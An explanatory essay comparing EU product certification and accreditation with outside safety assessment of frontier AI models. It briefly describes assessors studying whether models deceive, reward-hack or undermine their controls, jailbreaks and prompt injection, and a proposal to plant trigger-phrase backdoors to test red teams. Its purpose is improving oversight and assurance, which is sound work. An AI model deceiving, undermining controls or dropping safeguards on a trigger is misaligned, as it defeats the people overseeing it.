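# What product certification bodies teach about outsourcing AI safety assurance to vendors

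## How do private bodies certify products in the EU, and what do AI assessors do?

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. In the European Union, manufacturers can assess many goods themselves. For riskier ones, such as heart valves, lifts and gas boilers, the law usually requires a check by a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU member state has designated and "notified" to the European Commission. Many notified bodies are companies. The manufacturer chooses the notified body, contracts with it and pays its fee. Where the law requires the body's certificate, the product cannot lawfully go on sale without it.

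Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also use outside assessors. These AI assessors are firms and non-profits that test the models, attack them on purpose to see how they fail, and have recently begun to read internal documents on site. They work mostly under private contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and lawmakers have begun to rely on what such assessors report. Product certification is a natural place to look for lessons because it has had decades to find and fix its failures, though the two activities are more alike in their vocabulary than in how they work.

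### A breast implant on its way to market

The French firm PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a valid certificate. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by risk, from class I to class III, and puts breast implants in class III, which gets the heaviest checks.

The legal requirements are broad. The implant must perform as its maker intends, its materials must be compatible with human tissue, and the remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit. Harmonised standards provide the detail an engineer needs, such as how far the shell must stretch without tearing. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a technical standard, committees with many members from industry draft it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows the standard gains a presumption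 of conformity: authorities treat the product as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker who proves safety another way has to build the argument from scratch.

Once the design is settled, the maker looks for a notified body. The maker may approach one in any member state, provided the body is designated for that type of device. The body sets its own fees and must publish its standard rates.

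Reviewers then read the technical documentation, which includes the design, materials, risk analysis, laboratory results and clinical evidence. They mostly examine tests that the maker ran or ordered, though they can demand more. Meanwhile, auditors visit the factory to inspect the quality management system, including how the firm checks incoming materials, controls suppliers, keeps records and handles complaints. The visit matters because the documentation describes a design, and whether the thousands of implants that patients receive match that design depends on the factory's routines.

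If the evidence satisfies the notified body, it issues a certificate, which lasts at most five years under the regulation as adopted in 2017. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and prints the CE mark on the product or its packaging, followed by a four-digit number that identifies the notified body. The CE mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies with EU law, and no authority awards it.

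Checks continue after the first sale. The maker must collect complaints and report serious incidents to a national authority. The notified body returns for further audits, some unannounced. Public authorities also check products already on sale (market surveillance) and can order fixes or withdrawal.

The maker of an ordinary wheelchair or a non-sterile bandage goes through all this without a notified body. It compiles the file, signs the declaration and applies the CE mark alone, as do the makers of most household electrical goods. Legislators allow this because an outside review costs money, takes months and adds little when a failure would do little harm or when a standard defines the hazard so precisely that any competent engineer can test for it. They rely on market surveillance and the threat of penalties to deal with makers who cheat.

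The Commission applied this model to software when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) interpreted the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, although the text seldom used the word. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems would have to complete a conformity assessment before sale and monitor their systems afterwards, and in some cases a notified body would periodically audit their quality management. Mökander and colleagues' main requests were stronger safeguards where a provider's assessment rests on its own internal checks, and verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. The second request is probably more basic, since a kettle maker can be trusted with its own assessment partly because a standard defines a safe kettle.

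Several organisations stand around the manufacturer and its notified body, and it helps to know what each one lives on.

| Organisation | What it does | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | Examines whether a certifier is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work | Largely fees from the certifiers it examines |
| Designating authority | Decides whether a certifier may do work with legal effect, and can suspend or withdraw that right | Public funds, in some states with fees from the certifiers |
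| Notified body | Assesses the product or the factory and issues the certificate | Fees from manufacturers |
| Manufacturer | Designs and makes the product, signs the declaration, applies the CE mark | Sales |
| Market surveillance authority | Checks products already on sale and orders fixes or withdrawals | Mainly public funds |

In this table and generally, a certifier is any body that tests or certifies products, whether or not a state has designated it. In most product sectors, the designating authority relies on the accreditation body's findings. For medical devices, it conducts its own examination jointly with experts from the Commission and other member states. Much of the money in this chain comes from the parties being supervised, since the manufacturer pays the notified body and the notified body pays for its own accreditation. The market surveillance authority is the only checker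 that can examine the finished product without having been hired by anyone in the chain.

### An AI model under outside assessment

AI assessors' engagements vary a great deal, and few of their contracts are public. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published one set of terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026) describes six weeks of work inside OpenAI, starting in early December.

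Transluce and OpenAI first had to negotiate what Transluce would assess, whereas an implant maker and its notified body start from a statute. They chose OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, and Transluce will judge how well these tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task).

Other assessors at OpenAI cover different areas. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire alongside Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying subversion. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

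Transluce's contract with OpenAI also determines its access. Transluce will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. It will see selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety documentation. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members who get access, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

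OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed really free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

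Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors chiefly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. Under the regulation, a notified body's auditor in an implant factory can question the staff on the production line, whereas an AI assessor usually has to negotiate for that right.

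OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors have examined its models since GPT-4. Some assessors applied their own methods to early versions of a model. For GPT-5, groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested versions with and without safeguards, since a safeguard can hide what the underlying model is able to do. In other cases, assessors reviewed OpenAI's method and OpenAI ran the experiment. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it adversarially to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that, so assessors critiqued the procedure instead. OpenAI changed parts of it and recorded its reasons where it rejected their advice. This kind of review is more like a notified body's reading of a technical file than a laboratory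 test.

What assessors can find depends partly on when they get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that until recently outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using it internally for months, and a test of the model alone leaves out the monitoring and procedures around it. Practice varied, though. OpenAI said in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the launch candidates. Moving from testing a finished model to working inside the company is roughly like moving from examining an implant to inspecting the factory that makes it, and it is the part of the 2026 arrangements that most resembles product certification.

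Payment arrangements vary more among AI assessors than among certification bodies in Europe. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices, infrastructure and a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered all its assessors compensation, in cash or model credits, and that some declined. It also said that no payment depended on the result.

The client, whose product is being assessed, reads the assessor's draft. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models. It can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the complete findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety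 assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give a developer time to fix what an assessor finds before the finding becomes public. This is sensible for security holes, but it means the public may first hear of a flaw when the fix is announced.

One completed assessment gives some idea of how much a developer's review can remove. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied in 2026 how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended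 on them, and it did both. Readers therefore get the conclusions and a description of the missing evidence, but must rely on METR's account of how the two are connected.

Notified bodies are hardly more open with the public. People can see the certificate and, for an implant, a summary, but not the audit reports. However, a designating authority can require a notified body to hand over its file on a manufacturer, while at OpenAI the unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

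An engagement can also end with nothing published. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 classed both the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. They allowed research publications only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved them in writing, so findings stayed confidential if OpenAI did nothing. Several reports did appear on those terms, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. The 2026 pilots are better in this respect, since both Transluce and Apollo Research can describe the conditions they worked under. It is hard to know how typical these pilots are. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant non-public access through bespoke contracts that outsiders rarely see, and developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work.

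### The kinds of AI assessor

Four sorts of organisation do this work, and they differ most in who pays them.

Commercial testing and red-teaming firms sell technical skill. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can be made to fail or cause harm. For example, Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, assessed GPT-5's hacking abilities. Frontier developers are customers of these firms, much as implant makers are customers of notified bodies.

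Some AI assessors are audit and consulting firms. Anthropic lists Accenture among its evaluators, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes the defence contractor Booz Allen as one of many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. These firms know how to examine an organisation's procedures and sign a report about them. They also tend to sell many other services, sometimes to the same clients.

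Some non-profit evaluators refuse developers' fees. Curi notes that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and Transluce is working at OpenAI unpaid. Refusing fees removes the most obvious financial pressure, but it leaves these assessors dependent on donors. They also rely on developers for access as much as paid assessors do, and without it they have nothing to report.

The fourth kind of AI assessor is the taxpayer-funded government institute, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its response to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed their predecessors alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as sources of "an additional layer of validation". These institutes have mostly tested models that developers chose to show them, whereas a market surveillance authority can take a product off the market without the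 maker's consent.

### Flaws, thresholds and attestations

Press releases tend to call all of this work "testing" or "auditing", which hides how different the resulting documents are.

Red-teaming produces a list of ways in which the model failed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show that none does. A red team may find nothing because the model is robust, or because the team was tired and had too little time. People nevertheless hear "we red-teamed the model for safety" as an assurance that the model is safe.

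An evaluation, in the narrower sense, measures something, such as how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments or how long a software task it can finish unaided. The result is useful for decisions when someone has set a threshold in advance. OpenAI stresses that the software around the model, which it calls the harness, also affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes, and asks that reports state which claim the set-up was meant to test. The same model can score below a threshold in one harness and above it in another. CSET found that people often call this kind of measurement "red-teaming" too. The confusion matters because a failed attack is weaker evidence that a capability is low than a measurement can be.

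An attestation is a signed statement that a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. It is the only one of the three documents that resembles a notified body's certificate. Someone other than the client must have written the requirement, and it must be precise enough for two competent assessors to reach the same answer. The assessor must also be willing to sign a yes-or-no conclusion.

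Current AI work mostly lacks the requirement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, divides third-party assessment into confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model with independent methods, and supplementing the developer's staff with outside experts. The last is closer to consultancy than to a check. The Forum excludes assessments of regulatory compliance from its account and concedes that the lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities makes results hard to compare.

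Some recent work comes close to attestation. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions the argument assumes. A notified body does almost the same with an implant maker's file, except that the implant maker argues that it meets requirements in a statute, while OpenAI argues for a conclusion it has framed itself.

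In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was unpaid and had deep access, and its public disagreement with Anthropic is good evidence that such assessors can challenge their clients on substance. But Anthropic had set the threshold itself, and its ability to keep selling the models did not depend on METR's conclusion.

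Attestations also vary in strength. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. An attestation at the lowest level might still be worth having, provided its users know how much the assessor took on trust.

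A hospital that buys implants cannot repeat the laboratory work, and a ministry deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to use or allow is in much the same position. Each has to rely on a report that the seller commissioned, helped to scope, often paid for and in many cases read first. When is that reliance justified?

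## What does accreditation prove, and could an AI red team earn it?

A hospital or ministry that cannot repeat an assessor's work can still ask whether anyone competent has examined the assessor. European product law calls this examination accreditation. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) defines it as an attestation by a national accreditation body that an assessor meets the relevant standards for "a specific conformity assessment activity". This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because the accreditation body examines the laboratory, not the implant, and vouches only for the kinds of work it has examined.

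### From application to suspension

A laboratory that wants to test implant materials for toxicity applies for accreditation for a stated scope, which is a list of the tests it wants to offer, usually with a published method for each. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, runs a scheme for accredited testing laboratories. The FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories* lists Nelson Laboratories in Utah under biocompatibility (whether a material harms the body) and many laboratories of the safety company UL under basic safety and performance. Each laboratory must show that it is accredited for the current versions of the named standards.

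The accreditation body then reads the laboratory's documents, including its procedures, staff qualifications, calibration records and earlier test reports. Its assessors visit and watch staff perform some of the tests, which accreditation bodies call witnessing. If the applicant is a certifier, the assessors accompany its staff on an audit of a client's factory. Witnessing matters because a technician can skip a step in a faultless written procedure.

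The assessors list any shortcomings, and the laboratory must correct them. Then people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation, a separation that EU law requires. After that, the accreditation body makes periodic surveillance visits, each covering part of the scope. If it finds that the laboratory is no longer competent, or has seriously breached its obligations, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, though the laboratory can appeal.

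The European Union regulates the accreditation bodies too. Each member state appoints only one, which must operate on a not-for-profit basis. It may not compete with its counterparts abroad or with the certifiers it examines, sell consultancy, or own shares in a certifier. A certifier must apply in its home country, with a few exceptions, such as when the accreditation body there does not cover its type of work.

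These rules exist because an accreditation body that competed for customers would have a reason to be lenient with them. European Accreditation's *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025) warns that competition would lead to "accreditation shopping". European Accreditation is the association of these bodies and is defending its members' monopolies, but I think most people would accept the argument whoever made it. In the United States, laboratories can choose among several accreditation bodies.

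Accreditation bodies in Europe also evaluate one another, and national authorities must accept certificates from any body that has passed. Peer evaluation is a fairly weak final check. The UK's accreditation body belonged to this system for years, yet the Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised it for not examining certifiers rigorously enough.

International standards supply the detail that the regulation leaves out.

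| Standard | Who has to meet it | Role in the implant example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Governs how the national body examines, approves and monitors the others in this table |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Governs the laboratory that measures toxic residue in the silicone |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Governs how a certifier reviews the evidence, decides and issues a product certificate |
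| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Governs whoever sends the same silicone to many laboratories to compare their results |

### What a laboratory must know about its own numbers

A red team that wanted recognition as a testing laboratory would have to meet ISO/IEC 17025. Much of that standard concerns ordinary good management, but its requirements for measurements are difficult for a red team to meet.

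Method validation means showing that a method measures what its user needs to know well enough for the purpose. A laboratory that devises a new test for toxic residue would run it on samples with a known amount of residue. It would check how far the average result is from the true value, how much the results vary when the same technician repeats the test, and how much they vary between technicians. It would also find the smallest amount the test can detect and check whether a slightly warmer room changes the result. A laboratory that uses a published standard method has less to do, but it must still show that its staff can run it properly.

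Measurement uncertainty is the range around a result within which the true value plausibly lies. Suppose the limit for a residue is 10 milligrams per kilogram and the laboratory finds 9, give or take 2. The result is under the limit, but the true level could be as high as 11. The laboratory therefore needs a decision rule for how to account for the uncertainty before it declares a pass or a fail.

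Proficiency testing compares laboratories. An organiser sends portions of the same material to all of them, and they test it by their usual methods without knowing the answer. To score each laboratory, the organiser subtracts an assigned value from the laboratory's result and divides the difference by the spread the organiser considers acceptable. If the assigned value is 8, the acceptable spread is 0.5 and a laboratory reports 9.6, its score is (9.6 − 8) / 0.5 = 3.2. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

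### Two red teams and one model

Suppose two red teams each make 200 attacks on the same model, and each draws its attacks independently from its own stock. Team A succeeds 10 times and Team B 24 times, so their success rates are 5% and 12%.

Could this be luck? If both teams had the same underlying chance of success, the best estimate of that chance would be 34 out of 400, or 8.5%. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, would be

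√(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.028

The actual gap is 0.07, so z = 0.07 / 0.028 ≈ 2.5. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in only about one in 80 such comparisons, so the two teams are very probably not measuring the same thing.

Each team may have fairly estimated how often its own kind of attack works. Team A may have used published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that the developer had already trained the model to resist. Team B may have written long conversations that gradually lead the model to misbehave.

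The disagreement matters once a buyer sets a threshold, for example by accepting a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the success rate lies below 10%. The model would pass on Team A's interval, about 3% to 9%, and fail on Team B's, about 8% to 17%.

Other choices can move the figure just as much. If an attack works once in 20 tries and the team allows ten independent tries, the attack will succeed at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The rate also depends on the harness, the model version and the rule for deciding what counts as a harmful answer. A piece of silicone contains some amount of residue whether or not anyone tests it, but a model has an attack success rate only relative to a stated population of attacks and method of running and scoring them. Nobody can assign the "true" value for a proficiency test until someone has specified all of these.

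Real attacks are rarely independent, because red teams tend to find an idea and try variations on it. Suppose each team's 200 attacks were 20 ideas with 10 variants each, and that variants of the same idea tended to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.3. The 200 attacks would then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the gap between the teams would shrink to 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Readers therefore need to know how a red team's attacks are related, as well as how many it ran.

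### What an accreditation body could examine

Giving both teams the same 200 attacks would probably bring their figures closer together, but it would also remove most of the reason for hiring a red team. A fixed list contains only attacks that someone has already thought of, and a developer who knows the list can train against it. The model's score may then improve every year without the model becoming any harder for an inventive attacker to break.

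Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes a buyers' guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. According to the guide, good vendors produce novel findings through custom testing, as well as evaluations that others can reproduce. Its warning signs include stock jailbreak collections that a vendor passes off as original work, and scores that nobody can trace to a calculation.

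These two demands conflict less than they seem to because they apply to different stages of the work. Nobody can standardise how a red team comes up with an attack, but once the team has one, another team should be able to run it on the same model and see it succeed about as often. An accreditation body could already check whether a red team's attacks can be reproduced in this way.

Assessors could start with records by picking a finding from an old report and asking the team to produce the model version, the settings, every attempt, including failures, and the rule for scoring them. OWASP already asks for logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack. Assessors could also examine whether the staff know enough virology or network security for the work they sell, and whether reports give uncertainties that account for related attacks. A sensible accreditation body would ask when the team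 decided to stop, since a team that stops at its first success will report a different rate from one that always makes 200 attempts.

Skill at finding flaws is harder to examine, but an organiser could test it with planted flaws. It could train known weaknesses into a model, for instance by making the model drop its safeguards when a certain phrase appears, and give several red teams that model along with a clean copy. Because the organiser knows which flaws it planted, it can count both the flaws each team finds and the team's false alarms. Suppose a team finds 12 of 30 planted flaws. When the same team later reports that it found nothing wrong with a commercial model, readers will know that it missed more than half of the planted flaws in its test.

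Planted flaws resemble the failures the organiser had in mind, so a team could do well on them and still miss a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. Teams also remember the answers, so the organiser needs new flaws for each round.

Some similar work is already accredited. Laboratories that evaluate security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, and their work includes trying to break into the products. Accreditation bodies can also grant a flexible scope, which allows a laboratory to change or develop methods within a defined field. But the laboratory must still validate the methods it develops, and the two-team example shows that red teams are far from being able to do that.

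### The certificates on offer in 2026

Accreditation has reached AI mainly through management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers that audit these management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Certifiers already sell these audits. BSI, the British standards and certification company, advertises accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies.

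An accreditation body using ISO/IEC 42006 can judge whether a certifier knows enough about AI to audit a company's procedures. It does not judge whether the certifier can test a model, and the certifier does not have to attack one. A company could therefore earn its certificate honestly even if most of Team B's attacks on its model succeeded.

*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN/CLC TR 17894, 2024) is a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, and nobody can obtain a certificate against it. They review existing practice and work out which conformity assessment standard suits each kind of AI assessment. They prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for outside certification of high-risk systems under the AI Act and assign testing to ISO/IEC 17025. One gap they identify is the difficulty of turning terms and definitions into something an assessor can apply. The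 two red teams had the same difficulty with the word "success".

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing how a product behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents, systems that take actions as well as producing text. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The controls cover risks such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

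In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which licensed accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. The AICPA also opened proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria for public comment that month, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

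SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together cover more than either does alone. SOC 2 leaves out the risks particular to agents, which AIUC-1 tests for. But Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the areas AIUC calls Safety and Society. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, and a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

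AIUC also performs nearly every role in the scheme. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The auditors, whom the vendor chooses, collect evidence and write reports. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance keeps the company honest, because it loses money when a certified agent causes losses. This argument has some merit, at least for harms that the policy covers and that emerge while it is in force. But EU law would not allow an organisation with this combination of roles to be a national accreditation body, because it bars such bodies from offering the same services as the assessors they examine. When a vendor says that an "accredited" auditor examined its agent, the buyer should ask who accredited the auditor.

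### Three laboratories and the FDA

Some recent cases in device testing bear on how much protection proper accreditation gives when a laboratory is dishonest. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* name three Chinese laboratories that, in several instances, copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. They are CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, Mid-Link in Tianjin and a Soochow University institute known as SDWH. The FDA rejects all study data from these laboratories until they correct the problems.

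In February 2024 the FDA warned the industry about a rise in unreliable test data, and a week later its inspectors were at Mid-Link in Tianjin. MedTech Dive reports that they found a study in which many animals had gained exactly 0.5 grams, which Mid-Link's study directors agreed was impossible. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2024) followed in September. In a reply that the FDA quotes, Mid-Link promised to extend its investigation to all its operations and bring in an outside expert, but the FDA was not satisfied. It announced in May 2025 that it was rejecting data from Mid-Link and SDWH, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025).

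At least one of the three laboratories was accredited. IAS (2024), an American accreditation body, certified that CCIC Huatongwei met ISO/IEC 17025 from 29 May 2024. The scope runs to many pages and includes biocompatibility tests, such as whether a material damages blood cells. But the FDA's public summary gives neither the titles nor the dates of the falsified studies. They may have been older than the certificate or outside its scope, or IAS may have missed falsification in work its accreditation covered. The summary does not mention accreditation for Mid-Link or SDWH, so their status is unclear.

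The case is therefore weaker evidence against accreditation than it first appears, but it does show that a laboratory can hold a certificate of competence while a regulator refuses to believe anything it reports. This is possible because staff who know how to weigh an animal can do it correctly while an assessor watches and make up the numbers the following week. A proficiency test would not catch them, because they would have every reason to do the test properly.

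Copied results are also hard to spot in a single file. They show up when someone compares files from different clients, and the FDA is well placed to do this because many manufacturers send it their data. An accreditation body sees only the sample it asks for. The FDA now tells manufacturers to verify outside test results independently before submitting them, which makes hiring a laboratory less convenient.

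A second team can rerun a logged attack on an AI model in minutes if the developer has kept that version available, whereas nobody can weigh the same laboratory animals again. An accreditation body could have someone else repeat a random sample of attacks, which would expose invented successes fairly quickly. Invented failures, where a team claims to have tried attacks that it never made, would be harder to detect because a rerun might fail too.

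### Accredit now or wait?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for acting soon. The White House accord on outside assessors does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same pledge with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and outside review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and was the first auditor that AIUC accredited. She would therefore gain from such rules, but her description of the gap is accurate.

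The question has become somewhat more urgent because several US states have passed laws on independent verification organisations, which are licensed or designated to assess AI. Officials will need a way to tell good applicants from bad ones. European Accreditation wants the coming revision of the regulation to consider AI explicitly and accreditation bodies to build competence in it.

The objection is that an accreditation body would lend its authority to methods nobody has validated. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation methods as still maturing and the surrounding standards and accreditation bodies as nascent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 works on audits that examine how an AI system's parts fit together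 and how the system fits its surroundings. Nearly two thirds of these works proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and between them they proposed more than 28 different approaches. The searches date from late 2024, and practice has moved on since, but an accreditation body has little to check against while most authors in this part of the field are still inventing methods.

Early accreditation could also do harm. People already tend to hear "red-teamed" as "safe", and "accredited" would strengthen that impression even if the accreditation covered only how the team keeps records, because few people read the scope. Accreditation could also keep red teams using outdated methods. Once a named test set earns a certificate, firms have a commercial reason to keep using it after attackers have moved to something else.

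I find the objection convincing against any accreditation for "AI red-teaming" in general. It is much weaker against a scope that reads "runs the following test sets and reports success rates with their uncertainty", because an assessor can watch that work and find faults in it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar limit on the findings, which would apply only to the version and use that the assessor examined. A developer that updates its model would then need another review before it could keep citing the old result.

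Red teams should probably take proficiency tests with planted flaws before anyone accredits their ability to find flaws. These tests can begin without agreement on how to attack a model, since each team uses its own methods, and the scores would show which methods find which flaws. Government institutes or a group of developers could pay for the first rounds. Until someone publishes such scores, an accreditation body can vouch for a red team's records and arithmetic, but it has little basis for saying that the team would notice a dangerous flaw.

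## What do impartiality rules require, and do AI assessors meet them?

A red team that finds every planted flaw in a proficiency test might still play down a real flaw that would embarrass its client. Impartiality rules are meant to prevent this by limiting who may control an assessor, how it may pay its staff, whom it may send to a client and what else it may sell.

Notified bodies for medical devices must follow Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017). Article 31 of the EU AI Act contains similar but shorter rules for notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. ISO/IEC 17065 adds rules on how a product certifier reaches a decision.

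None of these rules binds an assessor that tests a frontier model under a private contract. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on how independent and qualified such assessors should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Assessors have also written their own rules, including AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from a network called the AI Evaluator Forum.

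### What a notified body may not do

People tend to go easy on their own work, so Annex VII bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from designing, making, supplying, installing or maintaining any device they assess. They also may not help design or market the kinds of device that a state has designated the body to assess. Article 31 has a corresponding ban for high-risk AI systems.

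Consultancy raises the same problem less obviously. A firm that advised an implant maker on its silicone and later assessed the implant would be judging its own advice. A maker could also buy advice from the firm to get an easy assessment. Annex VII forbids a notified body from providing consultancy to the maker, its suppliers or its competitors on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of what is under assessment. The body also may not have links to an organisation that provides such consultancy, so it cannot move the work to a sister company. It can still exchange technical information with the maker. For example, an auditor may point out that the maker's tests do not show how the implant's shell behaves after years of folding, but may not recommend a different shell.

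The pay of top managers and assessment staff must not depend on assessment results. This rules out the crudest incentive, a bonus for each certificate.

Someone who has worked for or advised a maker may not assess that maker or its sister companies for three years afterwards. By then loyalties will have faded somewhat, and the person is less likely to be judging something they helped design. The bar is narrow, since the person can assess the maker's rivals straight away. A broader one would be hard to combine with another rule in Annex VII, which requires product reviewers to have four years' experience in healthcare products or related work, two of them with the device, the technology or the science behind it. Many people with that experience got it in industry. The bar also covers only past work, so if an auditor hopes for a job at the factory they are auditing, the notified body has to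 deal with that under its general duty to identify and resolve conflicts.

ISO/IEC 17065 requires someone who took no part in the evaluation to review the evidence and decide whether to grant the certificate. An auditor who has spent weeks with a factory's staff may have come to like them, or may have made up their mind on the first day. A colleague who sees only the file is less likely to have either bias. But the colleague works for the same firm and may be reluctant to refuse a certificate to one of its large clients.

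A notified body must document who owns and controls it, and publish its top managers' declarations of interest. It must be independent of both the maker and the maker's competitors, because a rival could gain from a harsh assessment.

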